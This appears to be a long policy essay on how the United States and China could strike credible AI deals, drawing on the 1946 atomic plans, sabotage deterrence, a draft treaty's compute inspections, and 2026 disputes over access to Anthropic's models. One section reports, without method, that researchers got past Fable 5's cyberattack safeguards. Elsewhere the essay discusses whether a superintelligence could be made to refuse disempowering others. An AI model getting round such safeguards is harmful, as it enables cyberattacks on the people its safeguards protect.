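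Britain still had bargaining power because it shared control of the uranium from the Belgian Congo. In January 1948 it let the United States have the whole supply for two years and gave up its veto over the use of the bomb, in return for a limited exchange of information. Close cooperation on weapons resumed only in 1958, after Britain had tested its own atomic and hydrogen bombs. Since a close ally with written promises had to wait that long, a rival has good reason to ask for more than written promises.

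### When a threat gives a reason to comply

A threat to withhold a technology also depends on the follower believing that it will go without the technology if it refuses the leader's terms and will receive it if it accepts them.

Suppose access to chips is worth 40 to the follower, and the concession the leader wants would leave it worse off by 10. The follower should comply only if doing so raises its chance of getting the chips by at least 25 percentage points. A threat to withhold them can seem so firm that the follower expects a 10 per cent chance of getting them whatever it does, or so weak that it expects an 80 per cent chance whatever it does, perhaps because the leader's companies are lobbying to sell. In both cases, the follower has no reason to concede.

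American chip policy has given China reasons not to make concessions. Trump named no concession that would get China Blackwell chips sooner, and Nvidia's lobbying gave China some hope of getting better chips without conceding anything.

Fearon's work explains why it is easier to convince the other side that Washington will withhold chips than that it will supply them after a concession. The other side learns something from a threat only if making it involves a loss that might deter a less determined government. The chip controls involve such a loss, because American companies lose sales. They are good evidence that Washington is willing to withhold chips, but no evidence that it would keep a promise to supply them.

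Measures that strengthen the threat can also make the promise of relief harder to keep. The McMahon Act made it clear that the United States would not share industrial information without safeguards, but it also meant that a negotiator who offered the Soviet Union that information would need Congress to agree. A law banning chip exports to China would have much the same effect today. Mueller's chapter in the RAND volume by Kreps and colleagues refers to work by the political scientist Reid Pauly on this "assurance dilemma", in which the target expects to suffer whether or not it complies.

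Mueller also writes that a government is easier to believe when it says exactly what would trigger a response, but its opponent can then safely do anything just short of that. If the United States restricted chips until China stopped training models above a certain size, China might comply and train many models just below it.

### Ways to make a promise more reliable

The simplest remedy is to keep promises. *Sharing the AI Windfall* recommends that Washington start making commitments to share AI benefits in the next few years and honour them, so that it has a track record when the stakes are higher. The June 2026 order that cut off foreign users of Anthropic's models somewhat damaged any such record, and Mueller warns that reputations change slowly.

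A government's record of keeping promises is also better evidence of how it behaves while others can punish it than of what it would do if they couldn't. Fearon illustrates this with two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but both prefer living in peace to a gunfight. Rewarding good behaviour and punishing bad behaviour over time won't help them, because the one who gets shot can't punish anybody later. If a government could use frontier AI to eliminate a rival as an independent power, its years of kept promises might do little to reassure that rival.

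Some governments try to bind themselves by making their promises public, so that voters and allies will punish them for breaking their word. Patell and Guest doubt that this would be enough to make the largest promises about AI credible. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary if the country gained from it. Other governments punish a broken promise mainly by refusing later deals, which matters less to a country that no longer needs those deals.

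A law or a ratified treaty is harder for a new president to overlook than a secret note between two leaders, so one might have helped Britain. But Congress can pass a new law that conflicts with an old promise, and countries can leave treaties. Legislation seems most useful against carelessness or a change of staff, and least useful when a broad domestic majority wants to keep the technology.

The leader could also place something valuable with a third party, which would hand it to the follower if the leader stopped paying. In the worked example, a deposit worth 10 would cover the least the follower will accept, even if the follower did not trust the leader at all. The deposit would have to keep its value, but advanced chips soon become outdated, and a large sum of money may come to matter little to the leader. Model weights would need constant updating, and the custodian would have to protect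 them from thieves and from the leader. *Demonstrating Restraint* lists such escrow arrangements among its more speculative mechanisms, some of which depend on technology that does not exist yet.

Joint ownership gives the follower a claim on future gains instead of a promise of payment. But if the follower owns shares in the leader's AI companies, it usually depends on the leader's courts and government to respect its ownership. The follower would be better protected if part of the system, such as data centres, were on its own territory, because it could seize that part if the leader stopped cooperating. The leader would have to accept that the follower could also seize it without a good reason.

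The Quebec Agreement in effect created shared decision rights by giving Britain a veto over the use of the atomic bomb. Britain consented to its use against Japan in July 1945 and gave up the veto two and a half years later. The United States could have ignored the veto because it had the bombs. Belfield's idea of chips that start a training run only after every party approves would be harder to ignore, provided the leader could not bypass the chips or secretly build others.

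*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* suggests a more speculative version, in which a country builds a superintelligence that refuses to help it disempower others. As with the chips, instead of trusting the leader's government, a follower would have to verify that the system really would refuse, and that the leader could not retrain it or replace it with a more obedient one.

Agreements may also be easier to reach before anyone knows who will win. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* describes the United States and China agreeing to share some future resources while each is unsure which of them might dominate, so that each is insured against losing. Signing early doesn't reduce the winner's temptation to break the deal, so the essay still relies on AI tools for self-commitment and on third parties for enforcement.

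The remaining remedy is the follower's own ability to punish a leader that breaks its promise. In his chapter of the RAND volume, Fearon argues that AI is very unlikely to free any country from the danger of nuclear retaliation. To disarm a nuclear rival, a leader would have to find its submarines, mobile launchers and hidden weapons and destroy them almost simultaneously, through thousands of steps that it could never test together. Even perfect missile defence would not be enough, because the rival could smuggle bombs into the leader's country.

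Fearon gives the example of North Korea, which has a tiny economy compared with the United States but has never been forced by it to give up its nuclear weapons. He thinks a nuclear-armed country with no advanced AI could resist conquest in much the same way. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* is more pessimistic. It puts the chance that a country which alone developed superintelligence would gain a decisive advantage at above 50 per cent, though this is the author's personal judgement. Fearon's account of the practical obstacles is more persuasive, but he admits that his argument would fail against some imaginable powers, such as mind control.

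If Fearon is right, China could give up frontier development without putting its survival in American hands, so L in the model would be smaller than many people fear. Nuclear weapons can help protect a follower from domination, but they are not much use for making the leader deliver the computing power it promised, because nobody would believe a threat to start a nuclear war over that.

### Sabotage as a means of enforcement

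The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI, proposed a more limited form of retaliation in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). As Delaney summarises their argument in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, great powers will fear for their survival if a rival is about to develop superintelligence alone, so they will use force to prevent it, through cyberattacks or strikes on the project's data centres and power supplies. Each country should therefore expect others to disrupt a bid for dominance. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with mutual assured destruction, and think the threat alone might deter everyone from trying.

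In a bargain between a leader and a follower, the threat of sabotage would have two advantages. The follower could punish the leader before the leader became too strong to care, and the punishment would hit the AI programme that was making the leader stronger. Money in escrow might matter less as the leader grew richer, but a delay to its most valuable project would probably still matter. Suppose the leader would save 30 by breaking its promise and lose 60 if sabotage succeeded. It should keep the promise if it thinks sabotage is more likely than not to succeed.

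The threat of sabotage could also widen the bargaining range. If sabotage cut the leader's chance of winning from 70 to 50 per cent without improving the follower's chances, the leader would expect 30 from a race instead of 50, and would offer up to 70 for a deal. The follower would still accept 10, so a deal would be possible at any level of trust above about 0.14. The leader would need to believe that keeping the deal would protect it from sabotage, just as a follower needs to believe that compliance will end a ban.

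Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, are uncertain whether such an arrangement would be stable. Countries would have to detect a dangerous project and respond before it could reach a higher level of capability. That may be feasible while training needs many thousands of chips in large data centres, but new methods could make projects smaller or easier to hide. Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours an international halt to frontier AI.

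Barnett and Scher note that AI projects would have to be secure enough to keep terrorists from stealing their models, yet open enough for rival governments to see their progress and interfere with it. A leader that wanted to protect its work from preventive attack would naturally make that work harder to observe and disrupt. Mueller recommends reducing such vulnerabilities, but recognises that vulnerability can reassure a rival. He also notes that the American AI sector is so large and spread among so many companies that it would be hard to make vulnerable on purpose.

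Governments might disagree about what counts as a bid for dominance, because AI progress is gradual and a large training run could be for a commercial product or a military system. A government that acted too early would be attacking a rival over an ordinary commercial project, but one that waited for certainty might act too late. The target of quiet sabotage might not know who was responsible, or even that anyone had interfered, and so might not learn what it was supposed to stop doing. Open attacks would make this clearer but carry a greater risk of war. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of war in this scenario as high.

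Fearon's argument about nuclear weapons also weakens the case for early sabotage. If AI will not let a rival escape nuclear retaliation, a government has much less reason to attack the rival's data centres. But Mueller points out that leaders act on what they believe AI can do. If the Chinese government expected American AI to make China's nuclear weapons useless, it might order sabotage even if Fearon were right. American claims about how powerful AI will become would encourage that belief.

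Threats of sabotage share some of the weakness of nuclear threats as a way to make the leader deliver promised benefits. A follower might plausibly risk a crisis to stop the leader from gaining lasting control over it, but would be less likely to risk one over a missed delivery of medicines or computing power. Sabotage therefore seems better suited to enforcing limits on what the leader builds than to guaranteeing those benefits.

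Barnett and Scher suggest countries could make this kind of deterrence more stable by agreeing to let each other observe their AI work, as the Treaty on Open Skies allowed reconnaissance flights over members' territory. They could also dismantle some data centres, so that a country breaking the limits would need longer to get ahead. These measures would come close to international control, with sabotage as a last resort. Even then, two countries that no longer feared each other could rush to build superintelligence for economic reasons and lose control of it.

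## The order of steps and the checking of compliance

Two governments can agree on what each will give up and still disagree about who goes first. The side that goes first has only a promise in return, and how much it loses if the other side reneges depends on what it gave up. A country can restart a factory it has idled, but once it has told a rival where the factory is, it can't take that information back.

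All the main atomic plans of 1945 and 1946 were meant to end with no country owning atomic bombs, but they differed over what had to happen before that.

### The atomic plans

| Plan | What the United States gives early | What the Soviet Union gives early | What comes later | When the American bombs go |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bush, November 1945 | Basic science and open laboratories | The same | Inspection, with a gradual exchange of information about materials, plants and finally industrial methods | Last |
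| Cohen-Pasvolsky, December 1945 | The same as in Bush's plan | The same | The same stages, but one can begin before the previous one is complete | Last on the list, with no strict sequence |
| Acheson-Lilienthal, March 1946 | Theoretical knowledge | Consent to international ownership of its uranium | An international authority takes over mines and plants and spreads its facilities among countries | In phases, once the authority exists |
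| Baruch, June 1946 | Very little | A survey of its resources | The authority controls dangerous activities, and no country can veto punishment | After the controls are working |
| Gromyko, June 1946 | All its bombs | A promise not to make any | Committees exchange information and watch over compliance | Within three months of the treaty taking effect |

According to Zaidi and Dafoe, Vannevar Bush's plan was the first to stress a staged process that ended with the United States giving up its weapons. First, a United Nations agency would spread scientific information and give scientists free access to basic research. Inspections would follow. Countries would share the most secret practical knowledge only near the end, and would promise to use it only for commercial purposes. The Americans would have given up little in the first stage, since Soviet physicists already knew the basic science.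 That stage would have been harder for the Soviet Union, a closed state wary of foreign visitors, but it would have shown the United States early on whether the Soviets were willing to open up.

Benjamin Cohen and Leo Pasvolsky of the State Department led the committee that revised Bush's plan, which Byrnes was to take to Moscow. Their version allowed countries to start one stage before finishing the previous one. With overlapping stages, an argument over inspecting mines need not hold up an exchange of scientists, but the leader is less sure of getting inspection before it gives away anything important. Arthur Vandenberg, a leading Republican on the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, objected that the United States might hand over atomic information before any safeguards were in place. He complained to Truman, and the administration assured him that safeguards would accompany every stage.

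The Acheson-Lilienthal report argued that inspection alone would not be enough, so it proposed that an international authority own the dangerous plants. It also planned for a possible breakdown of the agreement. The authority would distribute its plants among several countries in a "strategic balance", so that if each government seized the plants on its own territory, none would be far ahead. Most staged plans try to limit the damage from a breakdown by choosing who goes first, but this one would have reduced it whichever country stopped complying. The United States would also have lost much of its lead, and the balance would have existed only after years of construction. The United States would keep its atomic programme running at least until the authority was set up.

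Bernard Baruch, a financier Truman had chosen to present the American position at the United Nations, made several changes to the consultants' plan. His version began with a survey of Soviet resources, while the United States revealed nothing comparable. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto" because the United States would give up so little in the early stages that it could abandon the process partway through and lose almost nothing.

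Henry Wallace, still Secretary of Commerce, made much the same criticism in a letter to Truman in July 1946. He wrote that the Russians had only two cards to play, American ignorance of their scientific progress and of their uranium and thorium. Washington, he argued, was asking to see both immediately and would then decide whether to go on with the game. A treaty could have met part of this objection by fixing the later American steps in advance. But it could not have forced the United States to carry them out, and the Soviet Union could not have made its mines secret again.

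The Americans had a serious reason for wanting to disarm last. They had brought most of their troops home quickly after the war, and Wu (1972) writes in *The Baruch Plan*, a study for Congress, that the United States tried to use the bomb as a substitute for a large army. Everyone could have watched the United States destroy its bombs, but the inspections needed to check a Soviet promise not to build any were supposed to come later. Still, disarming first would not have left the United States helpless, because its scientists would still have known how to make bombs and the Soviet Union had none.

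Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed the opposite order five days after Baruch's speech. Under his plan, countries would destroy their atomic weapons within three months, and each would punish violators under its own laws. Since only the United States had any bombs, it would have made the first large concession and received a promise in return. Zaidi and Dafoe report that historians think the Soviet Union proposed the plan as propaganda, without expecting the United States to accept it, and perhaps also to learn about the American programme.

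A compromise between these positions was possible. Bush and Groves's earlier idea of storing the explosive material as bars under inspection would have given the Soviet Union more than promises, while leaving the United States able to assemble bombs again.

Baruch instead focused much of his opposition on the veto, the power of each permanent member of the UN Security Council to block its decisions. He wanted to abolish it in atomic matters so that violators would face "immediate, swift, and sure punishment", possibly including atomic attack. Gromyko insisted on keeping it. Zaidi and Dafoe think the veto probably had no strategic value, because the only real sanction after a breakdown would have been the threat of war. They seem right, since a Soviet veto would not have stopped American bombers. Moscow may have valued the veto more as protection against being outvoted, which was a realistic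 fear.

At the end of December 1946 the UN Atomic Energy Commission voted on Baruch's plan. Ten members supported it, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which observers understood as a veto. According to Wu, the Security Council sent the problem back to the commission in March 1947, and the commission admitted a stalemate in its third report, in May 1948. The talks ended in November 1949, after the Soviet Union had tested its own bomb.

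A better sequence might not have saved the negotiations, because both governments were using them largely for propaganda by the middle of 1946. Wu also faults the United States for relying too heavily on a technical plan and paying too little attention to what the Soviet Union needed. Baruch's sequence is a good example of this, because it protected the United States well against Soviet cheating but gave the Soviet Union almost no protection if the United States stopped after the survey.

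### When inspection creates a new danger

The survey of Soviet uranium would have helped an attacker as well as an inspector. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) that this problem is the main obstacle to arms control. Checks must reveal enough to show that a country is complying, but the same information can make that country easier to attack. If checks strong enough to reassure one side would endanger the other, no agreement will be acceptable to both, even if neither intends to cheat. In one of their cases, Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, the government had reason to fear that inspectors looking for banned weapons would also learn how to attack the regime.

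In an invented example, a country would gain 30 by cheating undetected and lose 60 if caught. To deter cheating, inspectors need at least a one-in-three chance of catching it. Suppose the agreement is worth 20 to the country, as in the worked example with a transfer of 30, and each ten percentage points of detection reveal secrets worth 5. Adequate checks would then expose secrets worth about 17, so the agreement would still be worthwhile. If each ten points revealed secrets worth 8, the loss would be about 27, and an honest country would refuse.

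The loss is greater when civilian and military equipment look alike, because inspectors have to examine the equipment more closely. It is also greater when the armed forces use the technology widely, because a close inspection then reveals more about everything else they do.

Cold War negotiators faced both problems with rockets and satellites. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a freeze on ballistic missiles. The Soviet space programme used the same boosters and launch sites as the military, so the Americans asked to inspect both civilian and military sites, and the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s the Soviet Union was putting its missiles in underground silos and launching larger space rockets from well-known surface pads. The Americans could tell the two apart from a distance and stopped asking for inspections, which made the first missile limits easier to negotiate.

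The United States and the Soviet Union tried three times between 1978 and 1989 to limit weapons that attack satellites, and failed each time. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also disable it, and Soviet negotiators wanted to count the American space shuttle as a weapon. Inspections might have settled whether a spacecraft was a weapon, but the Reagan administration told Congress in 1984 that the information inspectors gained could create an unacceptable risk. By then, much of the American military relied on satellites.

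Nuclear plants were an easier case. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, so inspectors have to go inside. But they learn little there about a country's tanks or aircraft. In 1967 West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets, yet they also saw that inspection would reassure Moscow that West Germany was not building a bomb.

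AI models are more like satellites in this respect. Large collections of chips are somewhat more like nuclear plants, because inspectors can count the chips without learning what every user does with them. This suggests addressing the chips before the models.

### What inspectors could check in AI

The most detailed proposal for checking compliance is a draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The treaty would bind the United States and China first, then as many other countries as possible. It defines *superintelligence* as AI capable enough to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, and aims to prevent anyone from building such AI until that is safe, which might take decades.

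The draft would ban any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, slightly less than DeepSeek used for its V3 model. Runs using more than a hundredth of that amount would need approval. Countries would also have to move any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s to declared sites. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. They would take about a week to reach the approval threshold but two years to reach the ban, so a small secret cluster would be of limited use.

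Large data centres are the easiest thing to check. Scher and colleagues think that sites with more than 100,000 H100s are hard to hide because of their size and power use, and that intelligence agencies can probably find sites with around 10,000. They are unsure about sites with 1,000, and expect those with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. Because each government can probably find the largest sites already, declaring them would reveal little. If a country declared a site that its rival had already found, the rival would also have some evidence that the country's declarations were honest.

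Next, inspectors could measure chip activity from outside by recording power use, heat and network traffic, or they could require slow connections between chips. Scher and colleagues note that with the methods of 2025, training needs much faster connections than running a finished model, so slow connections would prevent training but still allow finished models to run. Inspectors would learn from these checks how busy a site is, but much less about how its owner builds models. The checks may become less reliable if training methods change.

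The draft also calls for countries to avoid keeping AI chips with other computers. It cites a similar rule in the 1991 START treaty, which banned long-range missiles from space-launch sites. Missiles and space launches had already become separate without an agreement, but an AI treaty would have to create the separation. This would inconvenience companies that keep AI chips and other computers in the same data centres.

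Inspections of the training itself would expose much more. For each run that needed approval, the draft would require the developer to show its code and data to officials of a new international body. American and Chinese inspectors would be at the site, and either country's inspectors could refuse permission. The body could also ask for copies of the model during and after training. Inspectors could not take away data or storage devices, but an engineer among them could remember a useful training method. For a leader whose advantage lies partly in its methods, allowing these inspections could be as large a concession as sharing a product.

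Checks on research would go further. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of ability falls threefold each year, so they would ban much of the research that causes this. Officials would interview researchers, track their jobs and place auditors in some organisations. They estimate that the leading companies employ around 5,000 technical staff, few enough to make monitoring large projects imaginable. They admit that a few people working on a different approach with ordinary computers would be harder to find.

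Checking that someone is using a finished model safely is also harder than checking that nobody is training a new one. Scher and colleagues judged that running the models of August 2025 would not obviously speed up the creation of superintelligence by much. That judgement becomes less reliable as developers use models for more of their own research, and any agreement would then need closer checks on everyday use.

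Military sites are particularly hard to check. The draft would give foreign inspectors less access to sensitive facilities and rely more on automatic monitoring there. Armed forces would probably insist on this, but a government that wanted to cheat would have good reason to do it there. Chips that securely report their own use could reduce the problem. One cited estimate is that good versions would take two to five years to develop, and the world would then have to replace or modify its existing chips.

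Even a simple list of sites creates some danger. Scher and colleagues point out that if countries gather their chips at declared sites, others can more easily disable those chips when someone breaks the agreement. They see this as a benefit because it discourages cheating. But a government that doubts its rival's intentions would see the list as a set of targets.

### How the draft handles stages and exit

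Scher and colleagues sketch six stages, which they call a hypothetical path, not a recommendation. The American and Chinese leaders would first make a joint declaration that includes a promise not to be the first to use AI in cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals and other critical systems. The promise needs no inspectors because it limits what countries do, not what they own. But a victim would discover a violation only after the attack.

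In the second stage, officials would set up secure channels and exchange confidential annual reports on their most important AI systems. The reports would cover each system's purpose, abilities and hardware, but leave out model weights and algorithms. Each country would also warn the other before large training runs. The incident channel that Washington and Beijing agreed on in September 2026 is a small step of this kind.

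In the third stage, countries would negotiate limits and test the compliance checks. The full agreement would take effect only in the fourth, and countries would have 120 days to move their chips to declared sites. They would then use the time gained to solve the safety problems, and build superintelligence once they knew how to do so safely.

This order leaves the most sensitive information until last, but it may repeat the fault that Wallace saw in Baruch's plan. The full agreement would normally allow members to buy AI chips from one another, a large benefit for China, but China would report its data centres and hardware two stages earlier. If the United States then lost interest, it would know much more about China's chips and could keep its export controls. The sketch mentions pooling resources in the second stage, but a definite offer of computing power at that point would give China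 a better reason to begin.

The 120 days could also have stages. Scher and colleagues suggest that countries might declare sites with more than 100,000 H100s within 10 days, then those with more than 10,000 in the following 30 days. This would give inspectors time to build their ability to find smaller sites. But a slower sequence is not always safer, because it would also give a dishonest government more time to hide chips.

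The draft's rules for surprise inspections revive the 1946 argument over the veto. A council that initially consists of the United States and China would have to approve each inspection by consensus, so either country could block an inspection of its own territory. But the draft also lets members act on credible evidence without the council's prior approval, first through sanctions and, as a last resort, through sabotage or military strikes. As in 1946, the veto would probably not protect a violator from force, but it would make its use more likely if a blocked inspection left a rival with suspicions it could not settle peacefully.

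A country that wanted to leave would have to give 12 months' notice. During that time it would hand over its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment or make them permanently unusable, and the other members could still use force if it later tried to build superintelligence. The rule is meant to stop a country from leaving with its chips and racing at once. But a great power that left because it believed its rival was cheating would probably ignore the rule, since obeying it would mean disarming while the rival kept its chips. Scher and colleagues accept that exit is difficult to control, and mention stronger measures such as switches that let each country permanently shut down the other's clusters. Such switches would also tempt a country to strike first in a crisis.

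*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, the July 2026 workshop paper, raises a different exit problem, which is when to end the limits for everyone, given the pressure to lift them too early or keep them too long. The draft treaty leaves the conditions open but suggests several, including a field of safety research with years of proven success and agreement that its methods work. The two main members would have to agree on any major change, so neither could lift the limits alone. This gives some protection against ending them too early, but it would also let one country keep them indefinitely if they helped it more than its rival.

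### A staged exchange in four steps

The following example uses invented numbers to show how a leader and a follower might divide a bargain into steps. If they complete the exchange, each gains 20. At every step both sides make a concession, and the table shows what each side would lose if it made its concession and the other side stopped.

| Step | What both do | What the leader adds | Leader's loss if the follower stops | Follower's loss if the leader stops | Who loses more |
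|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Declare their largest data centres and announce large training runs | Access to an older model on its own servers | 1 | 4 | Follower |
| 2 | Accept power and network meters at those sites | Rented computing power for running models | 3 | 3 | Neither |
| 3 | Stop training above an agreed size | A sale of advanced chips | 9 | 4 | Leader |
| 4 | Move their remaining clusters to declared sites and let the other side inspect training | A promise of new chips every year | 5 | 10 | Follower |

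At the first step the leader can end the follower's access to the model, but the follower can't take back its declaration, which may help the leader work out how the follower obtained its chips and block the same route in future. At the third step the leader risks more, because it can't recall the chips it has sold and loses part of its lead if the follower resumes training first. At the fourth step the follower is exposed again, because the leader knows where all the follower's chips are and can stop sending new ones.

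A side should take a step if it thinks the other will complete the exchange with a probability of at least

q = L / (20 + L),

where L is its possible loss at that step. The leader needs a probability of about 31 per cent at the third step, and the follower needs 33 per cent at the fourth. All the other steps require less. If the follower had to make all its concessions before the leader made any, it would risk 21 and need a probability of about 51 per cent. Breaking the exchange into steps can therefore make it possible for governments that do not trust each other very much.

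They could also make the most dangerous steps smaller. Suppose the chips account for 6 of the 9 that the leader risks at the third step. If it sells them in three equal batches, each after a period of checked compliance, it risks only 5 at a time, and the probability it needs falls to 20 per cent. The follower could ask for the first year's supply of chips before it moves its last clusters.

The commitment problem remains at the last step because, once the follower has moved everything, the leader has nothing more to gain by sending chips. It helps if both sides keep giving something up for as long as the agreement lasts. The leader might supply chips every year while the follower renews the inspectors' access, so each always has something to withhold.

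Small steps also take time. If each of the four steps lasted four months, the exchange would take sixteen months. If training efficiency tripled each year, as Scher and colleagues report, a developer would by then need less than a quarter of the original computing power to train an equally capable model. A limit on computing power that seemed safe when the two sides agreed on it would be too high by the end, so they would need to decide in advance how fast to lower it.

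## What developers control and what governments can trade

In the four-step exchange, the leader supplies an older model, then rented computing power, then chips. In the United States, companies own nearly all of these. Truman's government owned the atomic bomb, but a president who promised Beijing access to a frontier model would have to order, pay or persuade the developer to provide it.

In the worked example, suppose the follower sees a 90 per cent chance that the leader's government will keep its word, and an 80 per cent chance that the company will then deliver. Delivery is then 72 per cent likely, so the smallest promise the follower will accept rises from 10 to about 14. If the company would also lose 15 by supplying the follower, and the government has to make up the loss, the most the leader can offer falls from 50 to 35. A deal is still possible, but the bargaining range is about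 half as wide.

### How Anthropic chose who could use Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic gave its most capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, to selected organisations instead of releasing it to the public. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*, the aim was to give defenders of critical software a head start over attackers. The first partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software, and set aside up to $100 million in free usage. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing*, the independent developer Simon Willison (2026) wrote that the restriction sounded necessary.

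Bloomberg's *Anthropic, Trump Officials Meet to Discuss Mythos Access* (2026) reports that by 17 April the US government was seeking wider access to Mythos for itself. Later that month the White House told Anthropic that it opposed the company's plan to give about 70 more companies access. It cited security and a shortage of computing power, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. Anthropic replied that computing power was not a constraint, as Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026) reports.

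On 2 June Anthropic announced a larger expansion, to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says the company worked closely with the US government for several weeks beforehand. Each new organisation had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. Anthropic chose organisations whose software would cause a catastrophe if attackers broke into it, and estimated that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

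Anthropic did not name the new partners. Clubic's *L'Europe a besoin de l'IA américaine... et c'est justement le problème*, citing the Financial Times, lists France, Germany, Italy, Japan, India, Australia and South Korea among the countries with access. Anthropic also told the European Commission that it planned to admit ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026). Britain's AI Security Institute helped test the safeguards on the next model, Fable 5, before its release.

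Some foreign public bodies therefore had access, or were about to get it, on terms a company had set. Anthropic asked its partners for good security, but nothing suggests that it asked any governments to limit their own AI work. It was giving away access that a negotiator might have traded, though it had a good reason, since unpatched software in Germany or Japan endangers American companies too.

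OpenAI involved the government earlier, showing officials its GPT-5.6 models in late June, before launch. At the officials' request, it first released the models to a small group of partners whose names it had given to the government. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying this was not "quite the process that we think is optimal". In September, OpenAI limited the cyber capabilities of a later model, GPT-6 Astra.

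### The suspension of June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both were the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks and was available to everyone, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of Glasswing partners. Researchers at Amazon then found a way to get past Fable 5's safeguards, and the government learned of their report.

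On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic in a letter that it needed a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) reports that he threatened criminal and civil penalties. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off access for all users, including Americans.

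The letter relied on two legal powers, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) examines. A 2018 law lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on new technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation lets the department require a licence when an export might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

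It was doubtful that either power applied. The department had never before treated a model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as a controlled technology. It had also said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software on a remote server is not an export. A bill before Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the bill's supporters thought it had none. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities gave the department some grounds to worry about foreign intelligence services, but finds no precedent for controlling every foreigner's access on that basis. One Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

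Allies reacted with alarm. Antena 3's *Politicienii europeni, după blocarea accesului la Anthropic* reports that Al Carns, a British member of parliament who had just resigned as armed forces minister, said British researchers, companies and hospitals had been studying or trying out the model when a foreign government switched it off. *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance* (Chan, 2026) reports that the Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, said sovereignty required "unhindered access to AI". Earlier that month, Canada had announced a plan to help other countries build an alternative to the largest AI companies.

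The leaders of the G7, a group of large advanced economies, met in France a few days after the order and discussed a scheme to give "trusted partners", which could be countries or companies, access to advanced American models. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, argued that sharing was in both sides' interest. The French president, Emmanuel Macron, warned that nobody would buy American AI if Washington might shut it off at any moment, according to Japan Today's *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*. The summit ended without an agreement on the scheme.

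European researchers disagreed about what to do next. The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe* reports that Konrad Rieck of TU Berlin wanted Europe to develop and run its own models. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute thought Europe could not compete with Mythos or Fable. He proposed securing access through contracts linked to investment in data centres and backed by credible threats over trade.

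The government relaxed the order in two stages. On 26 June it allowed access to Mythos 5 for certain American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure, for their foreign employees and for Anthropic's foreign employees. On 30 June it withdrew the controls on both models. Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for and deal with security risks, to cooperate on procedures for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. He added that he could reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

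Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the company's side of the settlement. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 per cent of the time, though it also blocked harmless programming requests more often. The company promised officials earlier access to new models, quick warnings about serious misuse, and staff and computing power for joint research. Fable 5 returned for users worldwide on 1 July. Mythos 5 returned only for a set of American organisations, and Anthropic was still talking to the government about access for its foreign partners.

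### Leverage, safety or neither

The United States does not seem to have used the suspension to bargain with other governments. Lutnick named no steps that France, Canada or anyone else could take to regain access, and the conditions for lifting the order applied only to Anthropic. Yet the reaction showed that U.S. allies badly wanted access. Washington could have asked them to adopt common security rules in return for trusted-partner status, much as O'Keefe proposed in *Chips for Peace*. Instead it gave them a reason to look for other suppliers, although they may not find any soon. Semafor's *White House’s Anthropic block set to dominate G7* notes that France's leading AI company, Mistral, was seeking a valuation about one-fortieth of Anthropic's.

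The order worked much better as leverage over Anthropic, which made its promises while its best products were off the market. Some of those promises built on work it was already doing with the government, so it may not have conceded much. But other developers will have noticed the pressure Anthropic was under. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee in July that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the administration's voluntary process for new models (S&P Global, 2026).

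The order achieved less for safety. Anthropic tested the technique on other models and found that several weaker ones, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same software flaws. Every model it tried could also produce the one working attack in Amazon's report. If these findings are right, the suspension did not deny China any capability described in the report, and legitimate users lost a useful tool for more than two weeks.

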